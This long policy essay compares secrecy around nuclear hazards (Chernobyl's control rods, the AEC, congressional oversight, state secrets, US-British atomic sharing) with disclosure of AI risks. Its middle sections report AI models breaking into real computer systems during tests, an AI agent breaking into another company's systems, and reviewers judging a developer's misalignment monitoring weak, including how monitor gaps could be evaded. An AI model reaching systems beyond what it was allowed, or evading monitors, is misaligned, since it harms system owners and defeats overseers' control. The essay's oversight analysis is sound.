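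Control rods slow a reactor by absorbing neutrons. Each RBMK rod had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing section. When an operator pulled the rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the operator pressed the shutdown button, the graphite moved down and pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel. Because water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, the reaction there sped up before the absorber arrived. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

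Engineers measured this effect in late 1983, when they started up two new RBMK reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's Unit 4, which later exploded. The commissions in charge of the start-up tests proposed changing the rods and limiting how many an operator could withdraw until then. The scientific manager of the design warned that more analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The chief design engineer told the other plants about the problem and said he would correct it.

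Nothing happened for more than two years. Most people involved seem to have believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. Soviet investigators later found that even the chief designer's suggested limit would have let staff run the reactor with far fewer rods inserted than the operating rules required.

The Chernobyl operators knew they had to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core, but they thought this was to keep the power evenly spread. Nobody had taught them that with fewer rods, steam bubbles in the cooling water would increase the power much more strongly, or that shutting down the reactor could make things worse. The computer that calculated the rod equivalent was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. The operators also knew little about a 1975 accident at a Leningrad RBMK that had shown how unstable the design could be.

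During a test on the night of the accident, the operators had withdrawn almost all the rods. Shortly after they started the shutdown, the power surged and destroyed the reactor. The IAEA's experts think the rods were probably a decisive factor but cannot be certain. They criticise the operators for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was clearly not in the planned condition.

#### The account given in Vienna

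In August 1986 a Soviet delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov presented the Chernobyl accident to foreign experts in Vienna. The delegation acknowledged one weakness, the effect of steam bubbles on the reactor's power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. But it did not reveal the flaw in the control rods, and it blamed the disaster mainly on operators who had broken the rules. The IAEA's first report adopted this view, which many Western nuclear professionals also endorsed, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

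Foreign analysts then used the incomplete Soviet data to model the accident. Within about a year, some had found that the steam effect alone could not easily reproduce the surge in power and suggested that the rods had contributed. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect at another Vienna conference in 1987, though the designers had known about it since 1983.

In 1992 the IAEA withdrew much of its criticism of the operators. For example, the Soviet experts had said the rules forbade running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts, but no such rule existed. Anatoly Dyatlov, the senior engineer on duty that night, had by then served four years in prison. In *How it was*, Dyatlov (1991) blamed the accident entirely on the reactor's design.

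After the Chernobyl accident, engineers fitted RBMKs with a fast shutdown system that could insert its rods in 2.5 seconds. They also added fixed absorbers to the cores and changed the fuel.

The IAEA's experts attribute the operators' ignorance to poor communication, a regulator without real independence, and designers who did not follow up their own warnings, rather than to a formal secrecy order. Wider Soviet secrecy surely made these failures easier, since no newspaper, foreign engineer or local politician could ask why the rods were still unchanged. But information about the rods had reached the plants. In a later reply to the IAEA's experts, published by Nuclear Engineering International, Dyatlov argued that explaining a reactor's defects to its staff was no substitute for fixing them, and that a reactor that could explode in normal operation should have been shut down.

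### The case for withholding hazard information

Openness about reactor hazards had drawbacks too. WASH-740 gave the public a frightening number of deaths without a proper calculation of how likely they were. In 1975 the NRC published a much larger study of reactor safety, which concluded that earlier work had "deliberately maximized" the consequences. It found that fires, dam failures and earthquakes were much more likely than reactor accidents to kill the same number of people. If publishing a worst case frightens a country into burning coal for decades, the air pollution may kill more people than the reactors would have. On this view, the commission was right to hold back the 1965 figures until it could say how likely such accidents were.

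But the commission had eight years to add that context before the papers came out, and when they did, they looked like evidence of a cover-up. Outside reviewers were also able to examine the 1975 study, and they concluded that it had understated its uncertainty. The NRC stopped endorsing the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

A second argument for secrecy is that hazard reports can help attackers. A saboteur would want to know which pumps and valves are essential to a reactor, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC took down its website to check for such material. This risk justifies withholding floor plans and the details of some accident sequences, but not casualty estimates. A saboteur with access to an RBMK control room could have misused the knowledge that a shutdown might raise the reactor's power, but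 the plant's operators needed that knowledge far more urgently.

Secrecy can also encourage candour. Penney's committee wrote for the Authority, not the newspapers, and witnesses may have spoken more freely as a result. Accident investigators still have to balance candour against disclosure. One solution is to protect the testimony and publish the findings, which Macmillan did only in part.

### Evidence that Anthropic withheld from its risk report

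The best recent evidence on withheld safety information in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the chance that its models will cause a catastrophe. One section covers misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that this risk was low, partly because it monitors what its models do when staff use them.

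METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), read the private version of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

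A customer or legislator who read only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. With Brookhaven's revision, too, the unpublished evidence was less reassuring than what was published. This does not prove that Anthropic withheld the examples because they were unfavourable, since a detailed account of what a monitor missed could help someone evade the monitor.

The review was fairly independent. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. But they relied only on Anthropic's own report, so they could not check whether the company had left out other examples.

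#### Redactions about the speed of research

METR got much deeper access for a second project, which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic shared internal measurements, forecasts and interviews with staff. It then redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

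In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

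The public statement was accurate, but it made the company's early warning threshold for automated research sound further away than it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

Some readers accept the redactions in exchange for access to the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having even with them. He also wants Congress to demand the full version and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. That would let elected officials see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

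### What the reactor cases suggest for AI safety research

Outside reviewers are most useful to the public when they can say how much the missing evidence mattered. METR negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that nothing else it had to leave out was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers can tell that much more is missing from one of the two reports than from the other. Macmillan's White Paper did not tell readers how much the evidence it left out mattered.

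Classification would put this practice at risk. METR's right to mention redactions comes from its agreements with companies, which want METR's approval and can lose it. If the government classified the evidence, METR's staff would need clearances to see it, and officials could classify even the existence of an unfavourable example. A classified review could still work if its reviewers were guaranteed the right to publish their overall conclusion and to say whether secret evidence had changed it.

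Reviewers can also help a company find its own mistakes. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found a fourth incident in August, after they noticed while collecting transcripts to share with METR that the first search had missed some transcripts. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

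All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. By publishing the cause, Anthropic let other developers check their own tests for the same error. The staff at Chernobyl needed this kind of warning about the 1975 accident at Leningrad. But someone also has to make sure the fix happens, as the case of the rods shows. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the makers of the riskiest general-purpose models to reduce a serious risk, while the United States has no federal regulator with that job.

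The AEC's history is also a reason to separate the people who promote AI from those who judge its hazards. Anthropic assessed its own product in the risk report, just as the Authority investigated its own reactor. Moving the assessment to the government would not necessarily solve the problem, because the security agencies that assess frontier models also buy them.

### Where the comparison with reactors fails

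Publishing a detailed list of what an AI monitor misses could change the models it is supposed to watch, because companies train models on text from the internet and the list could end up in their training data. Publishing a control rod's defects does not change the rod, so safety researchers have a better reason to keep some examples private than the RBMK's designers had. They could still share those examples with other developers and trusted researchers.

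Evidence about AI hazards can also be valuable to a competitor. Details of how Anthropic speeds up its research might help a rival speed up its own, whereas nobody could have used the RBMK's control-rod flaw to build a better reactor. If publishing those details accelerated the AI race, it could make everyone less safe. As with the training recipe discussed earlier, this risk justifies withholding a method, but not a conclusion such as "monitoring is weak".

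Reactor engineers also understood their problem well enough to fix it. They could calculate what the graphite would do, and they knew that longer absorbers and faster rods would help. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence about research speed had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. With AI, disclosure is therefore less likely to lead directly to a fix, but insiders who are unsure have more to gain from showing the evidence to other experts.

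The timescales also differ. An RBMK could run for decades with the same flaw, so the designers' 1983 warning was still useful in 1986. AI companies replace their models within months, so evidence about a model's behaviour that comes out after five years will mainly be of historical interest. Much of it may be safe to publish after one year, when competitors have moved on. Redactions that expire quickly would therefore make more sense for AI than they would have for reactors.

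Anthropic has been more open than any of the three governments were. It invited METR in, and it admits to some embarrassing failures in its public risk report. Mowshowitz (2026) lists several in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. No law required the company to let METR see the private version, and it could end the arrangement at any time. The Atomic Energy Commission also began by publishing its accident study voluntarily, but stopped when the next results were worse.

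## How Congress and the courts have overseen secret programmes

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the nuclear programme from 1946 to 1977. Its eighteen members had a legal right to the findings of the Atomic Energy Commission's second accident study from the start, but the public did not see the study until 1973.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from one party in each chamber. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". In 1954 Congress put the same duty on the Defense Department for its atomic work, and required every other agency to supply any atomic information the committee requested. Because the commission and the Defense Department had to volunteer information, the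 committee did not need to know what to ask them for. The requirement to report "currently" was probably more valuable than the requirement to report "fully", because an agency that must report as it works cannot wait until a decision is irreversible.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could draft legislation, while most joint committees can only study a subject and give advice. Both chambers sent it their atomic energy bills, and it could send the same text back to each. If the House and Senate then passed different versions, members of the committee usually negotiated the compromise. The Atomic Energy Commission had to submit some decisions to the committee and wait, often for 30 days, before acting. From 1963 the commission's whole budget depended on a yearly law that the committee drafted. In their 1963 book *Government of the Atom*, Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal wrote that it was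 probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

#### What it caught

In June 1956 the commission's own safety advisers warned that they did not know enough to be sure a new type of reactor, planned for a site near Detroit, could run there without endangering the public. The commission did not publish the warning, but one commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed it to Congress. The commission then offered the Joint Committee the advisers' report on condition that it stay confidential. The committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, refused that condition and alerted the governor of Michigan.

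The commission approved construction anyway, and the Detroit reactor partly melted in 1966, without injuring anyone. But in 1957 Congress gave the advisers a permanent legal role and required them to publish their reports on reactor applications. Anderson achieved more by refusing a confidential briefing than he could have by accepting one, because accepting would have required him to keep quiet about a report that contained no military secrets.

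Another discovery shows the value of secret oversight. In late 1960 members of the committee toured bases in Europe where allied forces held American nuclear weapons. They found bombs loaded on foreign aircraft and guarded by a lone American soldier. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who travelled with them, suggested electronic locks. The committee pressed the incoming Kennedy administration to act, and in 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. The committee got the problem fixed without a public report, which would have told thieves where the weapons were easiest to take. It succeeded because it had the standing to visit the bases and the president took its complaint seriously.

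#### Why critics called it a promoter

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy mostly complained that the Atomic Energy Commission was doing too little. It pushed for the hydrogen bomb, supported Admiral Hyman Rickover's nuclear submarines, and wanted more power reactors built sooner. In 1957 it drafted the Price-Anderson Act, which capped what the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident. Several members came from states with large nuclear sites, and some stayed for decades. Chet Holifield of California served from the committee's creation until he retired in 1974.

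Seaborg told the committee in 1965 that an accident could be worse than the public had heard, but the committee did not make him publish the figures. Its members were well informed, but they wanted the industry to succeed. Other members of Congress who had doubts could not take a bill to a different committee, and they lacked the secret information to argue with Holifield on equal terms.

By the mid-1970s the committee had lost much of its support. Congress had split up the commission, several of the committee's leading figures had retired, and many members elected after the Watergate scandal distrusted both secrecy and powerful chairmen. In January 1977 the House took away the committee's power over bills and divided its work among several ordinary committees. The Senate soon did the same, and Congress abolished the committee by law later that year. The change gave critics of nuclear power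 more places to be heard, but no single committee has since had as full a view of the programme.

### *United States v. Reynolds* and the state secrets privilege

Government secrets usually come before the courts when someone sues and asks for evidence. In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, while testing secret electronic equipment. Nine of the thirteen people on board died, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

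The Secretary of the Air Force refused to hand over the report because the plane had been on "a highly secret mission". The trial judge offered to read it in private. When the government refused that too, he treated negligence as proven and awarded the widows $225,000. An appeals court agreed with him, but in 1953 the Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three, without reading the report.

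#### The procedure

The Court's opinion still governs the state secrets privilege. Only the government can claim it. The head of the department that controls the information must make a formal claim after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret.

The more the other side needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the government's claim of privilege. The Court thought the widows' need was weak because they could have questioned the three surviving crew members, whom the government had offered to make available. Once a judge is satisfied that the secret is real, however, no degree of need can overcome the privilege. If the government's statement and the circumstances are enough to satisfy the judge, the judge should not insist on seeing the document,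 even in private.

A successful state secrets claim removes the evidence from the case. The lawsuit can continue if the other evidence is enough. A judge may dismiss it if the plaintiff cannot prove their case without the secret, if the defendant needs the secret for a valid defence, or if any trial would risk revealing it. The evidence stays secret, and the judge does not have to review the claim again later.

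#### What the accident report showed

The widows settled for $170,000. The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and in 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father had died in the crash, found it through a website that sold old accident records. It did not describe how the secret equipment worked, but it said the plane was unsafe to fly because the Air Force had not fitted the heat shields that its own orders required to prevent engine fires. It also said that the crew had made mistakes and that nobody had properly briefed the civilians on how to escape.

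The families asked the Supreme Court to reopen the case in 2003, and it declined. They then sued in a lower court, arguing that the government had won by fraud. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled against them in *Herring v. United States*. It required proof that government lawyers had deliberately deceived the court, and it found that the Air Force's statements could be read innocently, as an attempt to protect details of the B-29 itself and not only the secret equipment. In 2006 the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal.

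The appeals court's reading is possible, since the B-29 was still an important bomber in 1948 and an enemy might have learned something from its faults. Judges also have little training in spotting which dull technical details would help a foreign intelligence service, which is a good general argument for deference. But the trial judge could have read this report in an afternoon and released the pages about heat shields. The decision made it easy for officials to withhold embarrassing facts along with dangerous ones, and *Herring* made that very hard to correct.

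#### Lawsuits between private parties

The government can claim the state secrets privilege even in a lawsuit against a private company. Five men who said the CIA had flown them to be tortured sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary that they accused of planning the flights. The government joined the case and asked the court to dismiss it, and in 2010 a federal appeals court agreed by six votes to five.

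Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose the NSA tests a model before release and records in a classified document that it is likely to break into a hospital's network. The model later does so, and the hospital sues the developer. The hospital would want the document, but the NSA could claim the state secrets privilege over it. The case might still go ahead on the developer's own test results. But if the developer said it had relied on the NSA's findings and could not defend itself without them, a judge might dismiss the claim.

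Companies can also lose in court because of secrecy. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two contractors said they had failed to build a stealth aircraft because the Navy had withheld secret technology. The Supreme Court found that judges could not examine that defence without risking secrets, so it let neither side recover money from the other.

### Secret environmental review in Hawaii

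Federal law requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects and normally to publish the results. In the late 1970s the Navy built storage bunkers on Oahu that could hold nuclear weapons, but refused to confirm or deny that it would store any there. A local peace group sued to make the Navy produce an environmental study.

In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the Navy would have to prepare a study if it planned to store nuclear weapons, but could keep that study secret. Because the plan was also secret, the Court concluded that no judge could check whether the Navy had complied, which left the neighbours unable to enforce the requirement in court.

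Even so, a secret study can improve a decision, because the officials who write it have to consider what might go wrong. This works only if they are conscientious or if someone else with access checks their work. An agency that classified an AI model's safety assessment could use the same reasoning, although a court would first have to find that a law required the assessment. Executive Order 14409 creates no right to such an assessment.

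### The tools Congress added later

Congress built most of today's oversight system after investigations in the 1970s exposed illegal spying on Americans.

| Tool | Who learns of the secret | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| House and Senate intelligence committees | Members and cleared staff | In principle, before significant activities begin | Hold closed hearings, write laws, limit money |
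| Limited briefings on covert action | Eight congressional leaders | Normally before the action starts | Object in private |
| Reports on special access programmes, which have stricter rules than ordinary secrets | The defence committees, or only their leaders for the most sensitive programmes | 30 days before a programme starts, then yearly | Question officials, limit money |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Judges, government lawyers and sometimes a company | Usually before surveillance begins | Approve, change or refuse an order |
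| Inspectors general | Investigators inside the agency, then its head and Congress | Usually afterwards | Investigate and recommend |

The intelligence committees inherited the Joint Committee's right to be "fully and currently informed". They cannot veto an operation, but they can attach conditions to the yearly bill that authorises intelligence spending. They also have procedures for releasing classified information, although the president can object and force a vote of the full chamber. A member can reveal a secret in a debate or hearing without being prosecuted, as Senator Mike Gravel did with the Pentagon Papers in 1971. Colleagues could still punish the member, and agencies might stop sharing information.

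Briefings limited to eight leaders work badly for technical subjects, though they make sense for a covert operation in which a leak could get agents killed. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a restricted briefing on the NSA's surveillance without warrants. He could not consult his staff or a lawyer. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Cheney, he said he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities", and he kept a sealed copy. The public saw the letter only after *The New York Times* exposed the programme in 2005. The programme was arguably not covert action, in which case both intelligence committees should have heard about it. The same objection would apply if a president told only eight people about the testing of AI models.

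Unlike the other tools, the surveillance court gives private companies a judge who can see the secrets and rule on an order. In 2007 Yahoo refused to comply with government demands for customers' messages and argued its case in secret. It lost in 2008, after the government threatened fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo could not tell its customers about the case, and the public did not learn until 2013 which company had fought it.

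Inspectors general can read almost anything in their own agency and can pass an employee's urgent complaint to Congress. Their independence depends on job security, but in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

### What Congress has learned about frontier AI

As Hickok noted, the June order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress. The intelligence committees have a right to hear about the NSA's "intelligence activities", but the administration could argue that testing an American company's product does not count as one. The armed services committees also oversee the NSA because it is part of the Defense Department. Congress has ways to find out about the classified tests, but no law clearly requires officials to report each designation, delay or request.

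The best public indication of how much five Democratic senators knew is a letter they sent on August 4, the day the White House went through its framework with selected companies. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) reproduces the text. The senators asked which officials decide that a model is a risk, by what standards and under what law. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and insisted that the administration keep Congress "fully apprised" when using powers Congress has delegated.

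Mark Warner, the vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, signed the letter. He may have asked which agencies made the decisions because officials had told Congress very little, or because he wanted to get on the public record what he had already heard in private, as senators sometimes do with such letters.

Before the dispute over cryptography, the senators had asked what legal authority officials relied on when they asked a company, "formally or informally", to change a model, especially under threat of an export control. They also asked how officials recorded such requests. A full answer would have established some paper trail for the NSA's later requests to pause research. VandeHei, who reported on the private talks behind those requests, does not say whether anyone told the intelligence committees.

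#### Warner's remark in June

On June 11 Warner said that General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, had told him in a private briefing that Anthropic's Mythos needed only hours to break into "almost all" of the government's classified systems. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reported that no agency had publicly confirmed the claim. The article refers to systems the model "was tested against", so Rudd was presumably describing an authorised exercise and not an attack.

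It is unclear where Warner made the remark. The Senate Banking Committee, on which he sits, held an AI hearing that day, described in *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026), but IBTimes UK does not connect the remark to the hearing. The public learned of an alarming result because one senator chose to repeat it, and he gave it only one sentence. Without a transcript or the test results, outsiders cannot tell how many systems the model attacked, how well defended they were or how much help it had.

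#### Briefings and private meetings

Large briefings have reached more members but revealed even less. In July 2023 defence, intelligence and White House officials gave about 70 senators a classified briefing on AI. The Senate majority leader said little about it publicly beyond calling it a ‘candid, wake up call’, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*.

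Members also hear directly from companies. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Warner arranged to meet OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang in his office. His spokesperson would not disclose the agenda, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*. Such meetings are quick and can be frank, but the executives choose what to mention.

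Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, founded an AI safety caucus in November. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the caucus plans to have developers, officials and independent experts brief lawmakers. A caucus is a voluntary group without subpoena power, so it depends on the goodwill of the people it invites.

### What the 2026 bills would require

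Several bills would replace some of this goodwill with legal duties. They differ most in what they would tell Congress.

#### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the most direct bill in June. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would decide which models and developers pose significant risks. Those developers would have seven days to report certain events to the department, including a model evading human control, theft of model weights, serious hacking or weapons capabilities, and near misses where only luck prevented disaster. A developer that failed to report could be fined up to $2 million a day.

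If a report revealed an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, the department would have to inform ten members of Congress within 48 hours: the four party leaders and the chairs of six committees, including both intelligence committees. The bill leaves out the intelligence committees' senior minority members, who are included in the briefings for eight leaders. Under this rule, Warner would therefore have learned of such a risk in 2026 only if a colleague told him.

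A second gap in the text is that it sets no deadline for telling Congress about a first report that is serious but not urgent, so the department could keep such a report to itself. The text does set a 30-day deadline for telling Congress about "supplemental" reports, which developers file when they have more information. Sponsors could easily fix the gap.

The bill also covers AI-automated research. A developer would have to report evidence that a model "when unprompted" can greatly speed up AI development, if the developer believes this could seriously affect national security or public safety. The company in the earlier example, which found that its research speed had doubled, might not have to report this. Staff had told its agents to design and run experiments, so its lawyers could argue that the models were prompted. Congress could close this gap by requiring a report whenever measured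 research speed passes a set level, whether or not the models were prompted.

The public would not see these reports, because the bill exempts them from freedom of information laws. It also bars their use in lawsuits against the developer that filed them. Governments could use them to respond to a danger but not to regulate the developer. These protections should encourage companies to report early and honestly. But the ten members could not easily act on the reports, both because of these limits and because the bill does not say whether they may share the information with their committees or staff.

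#### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is a broader discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish their safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office. Developers would report critical incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were at risk. The draft would also protect whistleblowers and have Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, examine how well companies secure their model weights.

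The summary does not mention any duty to tell Congress about individual incidents. In July the sponsors turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would shorten the normal deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Large developers would also have to give the Commerce Department a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use only in-house, which the White House framework may never cover.

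Congress would get a yearly report of anonymised totals, starting by January 2028, that left out anything that could compromise national security or a trade secret. But any state attorney general who asked would receive the actual incident reports and summaries of in-house risks. If those officials can be trusted with the details, surely a congressional committee with cleared staff can be too.

Companies could redact what they publish, but they would have to explain each redaction and send the department a complete copy. This rule is better than the one in *Reynolds* because someone outside the organisation that wants the secret always gets to read the complete version.

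#### Prospects

By mid-September, House committees had passed 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Pressure has since grown in both parties. That month, Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, pressed the White House for more oversight and warned of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and power grids (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*).

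Hashim and colleagues describe one of the newest proposals, a bipartisan draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. These evaluators would learn about a dangerous model before anyone else in government. But most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and their committee chairs will be able to subpoena companies and officials without waiting for a new law.

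### Which tool fits private AI companies

The Joint Committee's right to be "fully and currently informed" is the best model because it does not depend on an emergency, a lawsuit or a senator happening to ask the right question. It also gives the information to people who can change the law and have staff to analyse it. A briefing for eight leaders leaves out the staff, and judging an AI model takes technical help of the kind Rockefeller was denied. An inspector general could investigate how the NSA treats companies, but has no general power to investigate the companies themselves.

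Congress would have to adapt the old rule. In 1946 the commission owned nearly all the important information about atomic energy, so requiring the commission to report was enough. Today the NSA knows only what companies show it. Companies would have to report to an agency, as in Moran's bill, and the agency would have to pass the reports to the relevant committees, including their minority members. The duty to report should also cover officials' informal requests to companies. If officials had been required to notify the committees within a week of asking a company to delay a model or stop research, Congress would have known about the pause in cryptography in time to question it.

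The old committee's monopoly over legislation is not worth copying. If the intelligence and commerce committees both received the reports, neither could easily shield the industry from the other's scrutiny, although companies would have to answer to more people.

A company that objects to a government demand needs to be able to go to court as well as to a congressional committee. Congress could let AI companies challenge secret restrictions in a closed court, as Yahoo did, and set a deadline for publishing as much of the ruling as possible. This would be a useful addition but a poor main safeguard, because it depends on a company being willing to bring a case, and a company would not challenge secrecy that suited it.

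The strongest objection to informing more members of Congress is that they might leak. In November 1949 Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the Joint Committee, revealed on television that the United States was working on a far more powerful bomb. The committee's staff also sent the physicist John Wheeler a secret paper about the hydrogen bomb to check, and in January 1953 he lost it on a train. An AI training method could leak even more easily.

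Committees can do most of their work without such details. To question the company whose research speed had doubled, they would need the measurement, the evidence behind it and any request from officials to keep the speedup secret. The training recipe could stay at the company, where a cleared expert working for the committee could inspect it if members doubted what they had heard.

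## The Atomic Energy Act's break with Britain and the sharing of AI knowledge with allies

In 1946 Congress cut Britain off from American atomic research, without knowing that two presidents had promised in writing to keep sharing it. The break lasted twelve years. In 2026 American officials faced a similar choice about how much to tell allies about frontier AI.

### The wartime partnership

Britain led atomic bomb research at first. In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb might need only a few kilograms of uranium-235. President Roosevelt proposed a joint project in October 1941, but the British replied coolly, partly because they doubted that Americans could keep secrets. Within a year the American project was far larger than Britain's, and American officials saw less to gain from sharing. In January 1943 they limited exchange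 to information the recipient could use during the war, which shut Britain out of most of the work.

Roosevelt and Churchill repaired the partnership with the Quebec Agreement, which they signed in secret that August. They agreed to pool their resources and never to use the bomb against each other. Neither country would use it against anyone else, or tell anyone else about it, without the other's consent. British scientists then joined the Los Alamos laboratory, though General Groves kept them away from the plutonium plants.

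In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that the collaboration should continue after the war until both decided to end it. Roosevelt died the next April, and American officials could not find their copy of the agreement, which someone had filed with naval papers. President Truman signed a promise of "full and effective cooperation" in November 1945. Five months later he told the British that it did not oblige the United States to help them build an atomic plant.

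### The ban and the British bomb

The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 made no exception for wartime partners. It banned exchanges about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked, and its rules on Restricted Data barred sharing weapon designs. Opinion in Congress had hardened because of a spy scandal involving Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had passed secrets to the Soviet Union while working in Canada.

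Senator McMahon, the Act's sponsor, first saw the Quebec Agreement in 1952, and told Churchill that there would have been no such Act if Congress had known about it. He may have been saying this to be polite, since the senators who learned of the agreement in 1947 were mostly angry that it gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb.

A small group of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb. They resented the break, feared that the United States would retreat into isolation, and wanted Britain to remain a great power. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had told colleagues that a British bomb needed a "bloody Union Jack on top of it".

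William Penney and other British veterans of Los Alamos could reconstruct much of the bomb's design from memory. Plutonium production was harder because the British had not seen the American plants, so their engineers had to develop most of the machinery themselves. Britain exploded its first bomb off Australia on October 3, 1952, nearly six years after deciding to build one. Four weeks later the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which Britain did not yet have.

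### The 1948 arrangement and the Fuchs case

By late 1947 the United States was short of uranium, and Britain had a claim to half the ore from the Belgian Congo. In January 1948 the two governments reached an informal arrangement that they called a modus vivendi, partly to avoid submitting a formal agreement to Congress. Britain gave up its veto over the use of the bomb and let the United States take all the Congo's ore for two years. In return it received information in nine technical areas, including health and safety and the detection of distant nuclear explosions, but nothing on how to make weapons.

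In 1949 the American and British governments discussed a much closer partnership. Under the plan, most production would take place in the United States, British scientists would work there, and Britain would receive some finished bombs. The talks collapsed early in 1950, when Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Fuchs, a German-born physicist, had gone to Los Alamos with the British team and had given Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. American officials had relied on British assurances that he was trustworthy.

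### What reopened the exchange

When Congress rewrote the Act in 1954, it let allies learn the size, weight and effects of American weapons so that they could plan to use them or defend against them. Two events in late 1957 made much broader sharing possible. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, persuaded President Eisenhower that the allies must not duplicate each other's research. Britain then tested its own hydrogen bomb on November 8.

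Congress amended the Act the following summer, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on July 3, 1958. Under the amendment, the United States could share weapon designs only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. In practice, only Britain qualified.

Britain had other things to offer, including bases for American bombers and, later, plutonium, which it exchanged for enriched uranium. It had also tightened its background checks on officials after the Fuchs case. The agreement is still in force, and in 2024 the governments removed its expiry date.

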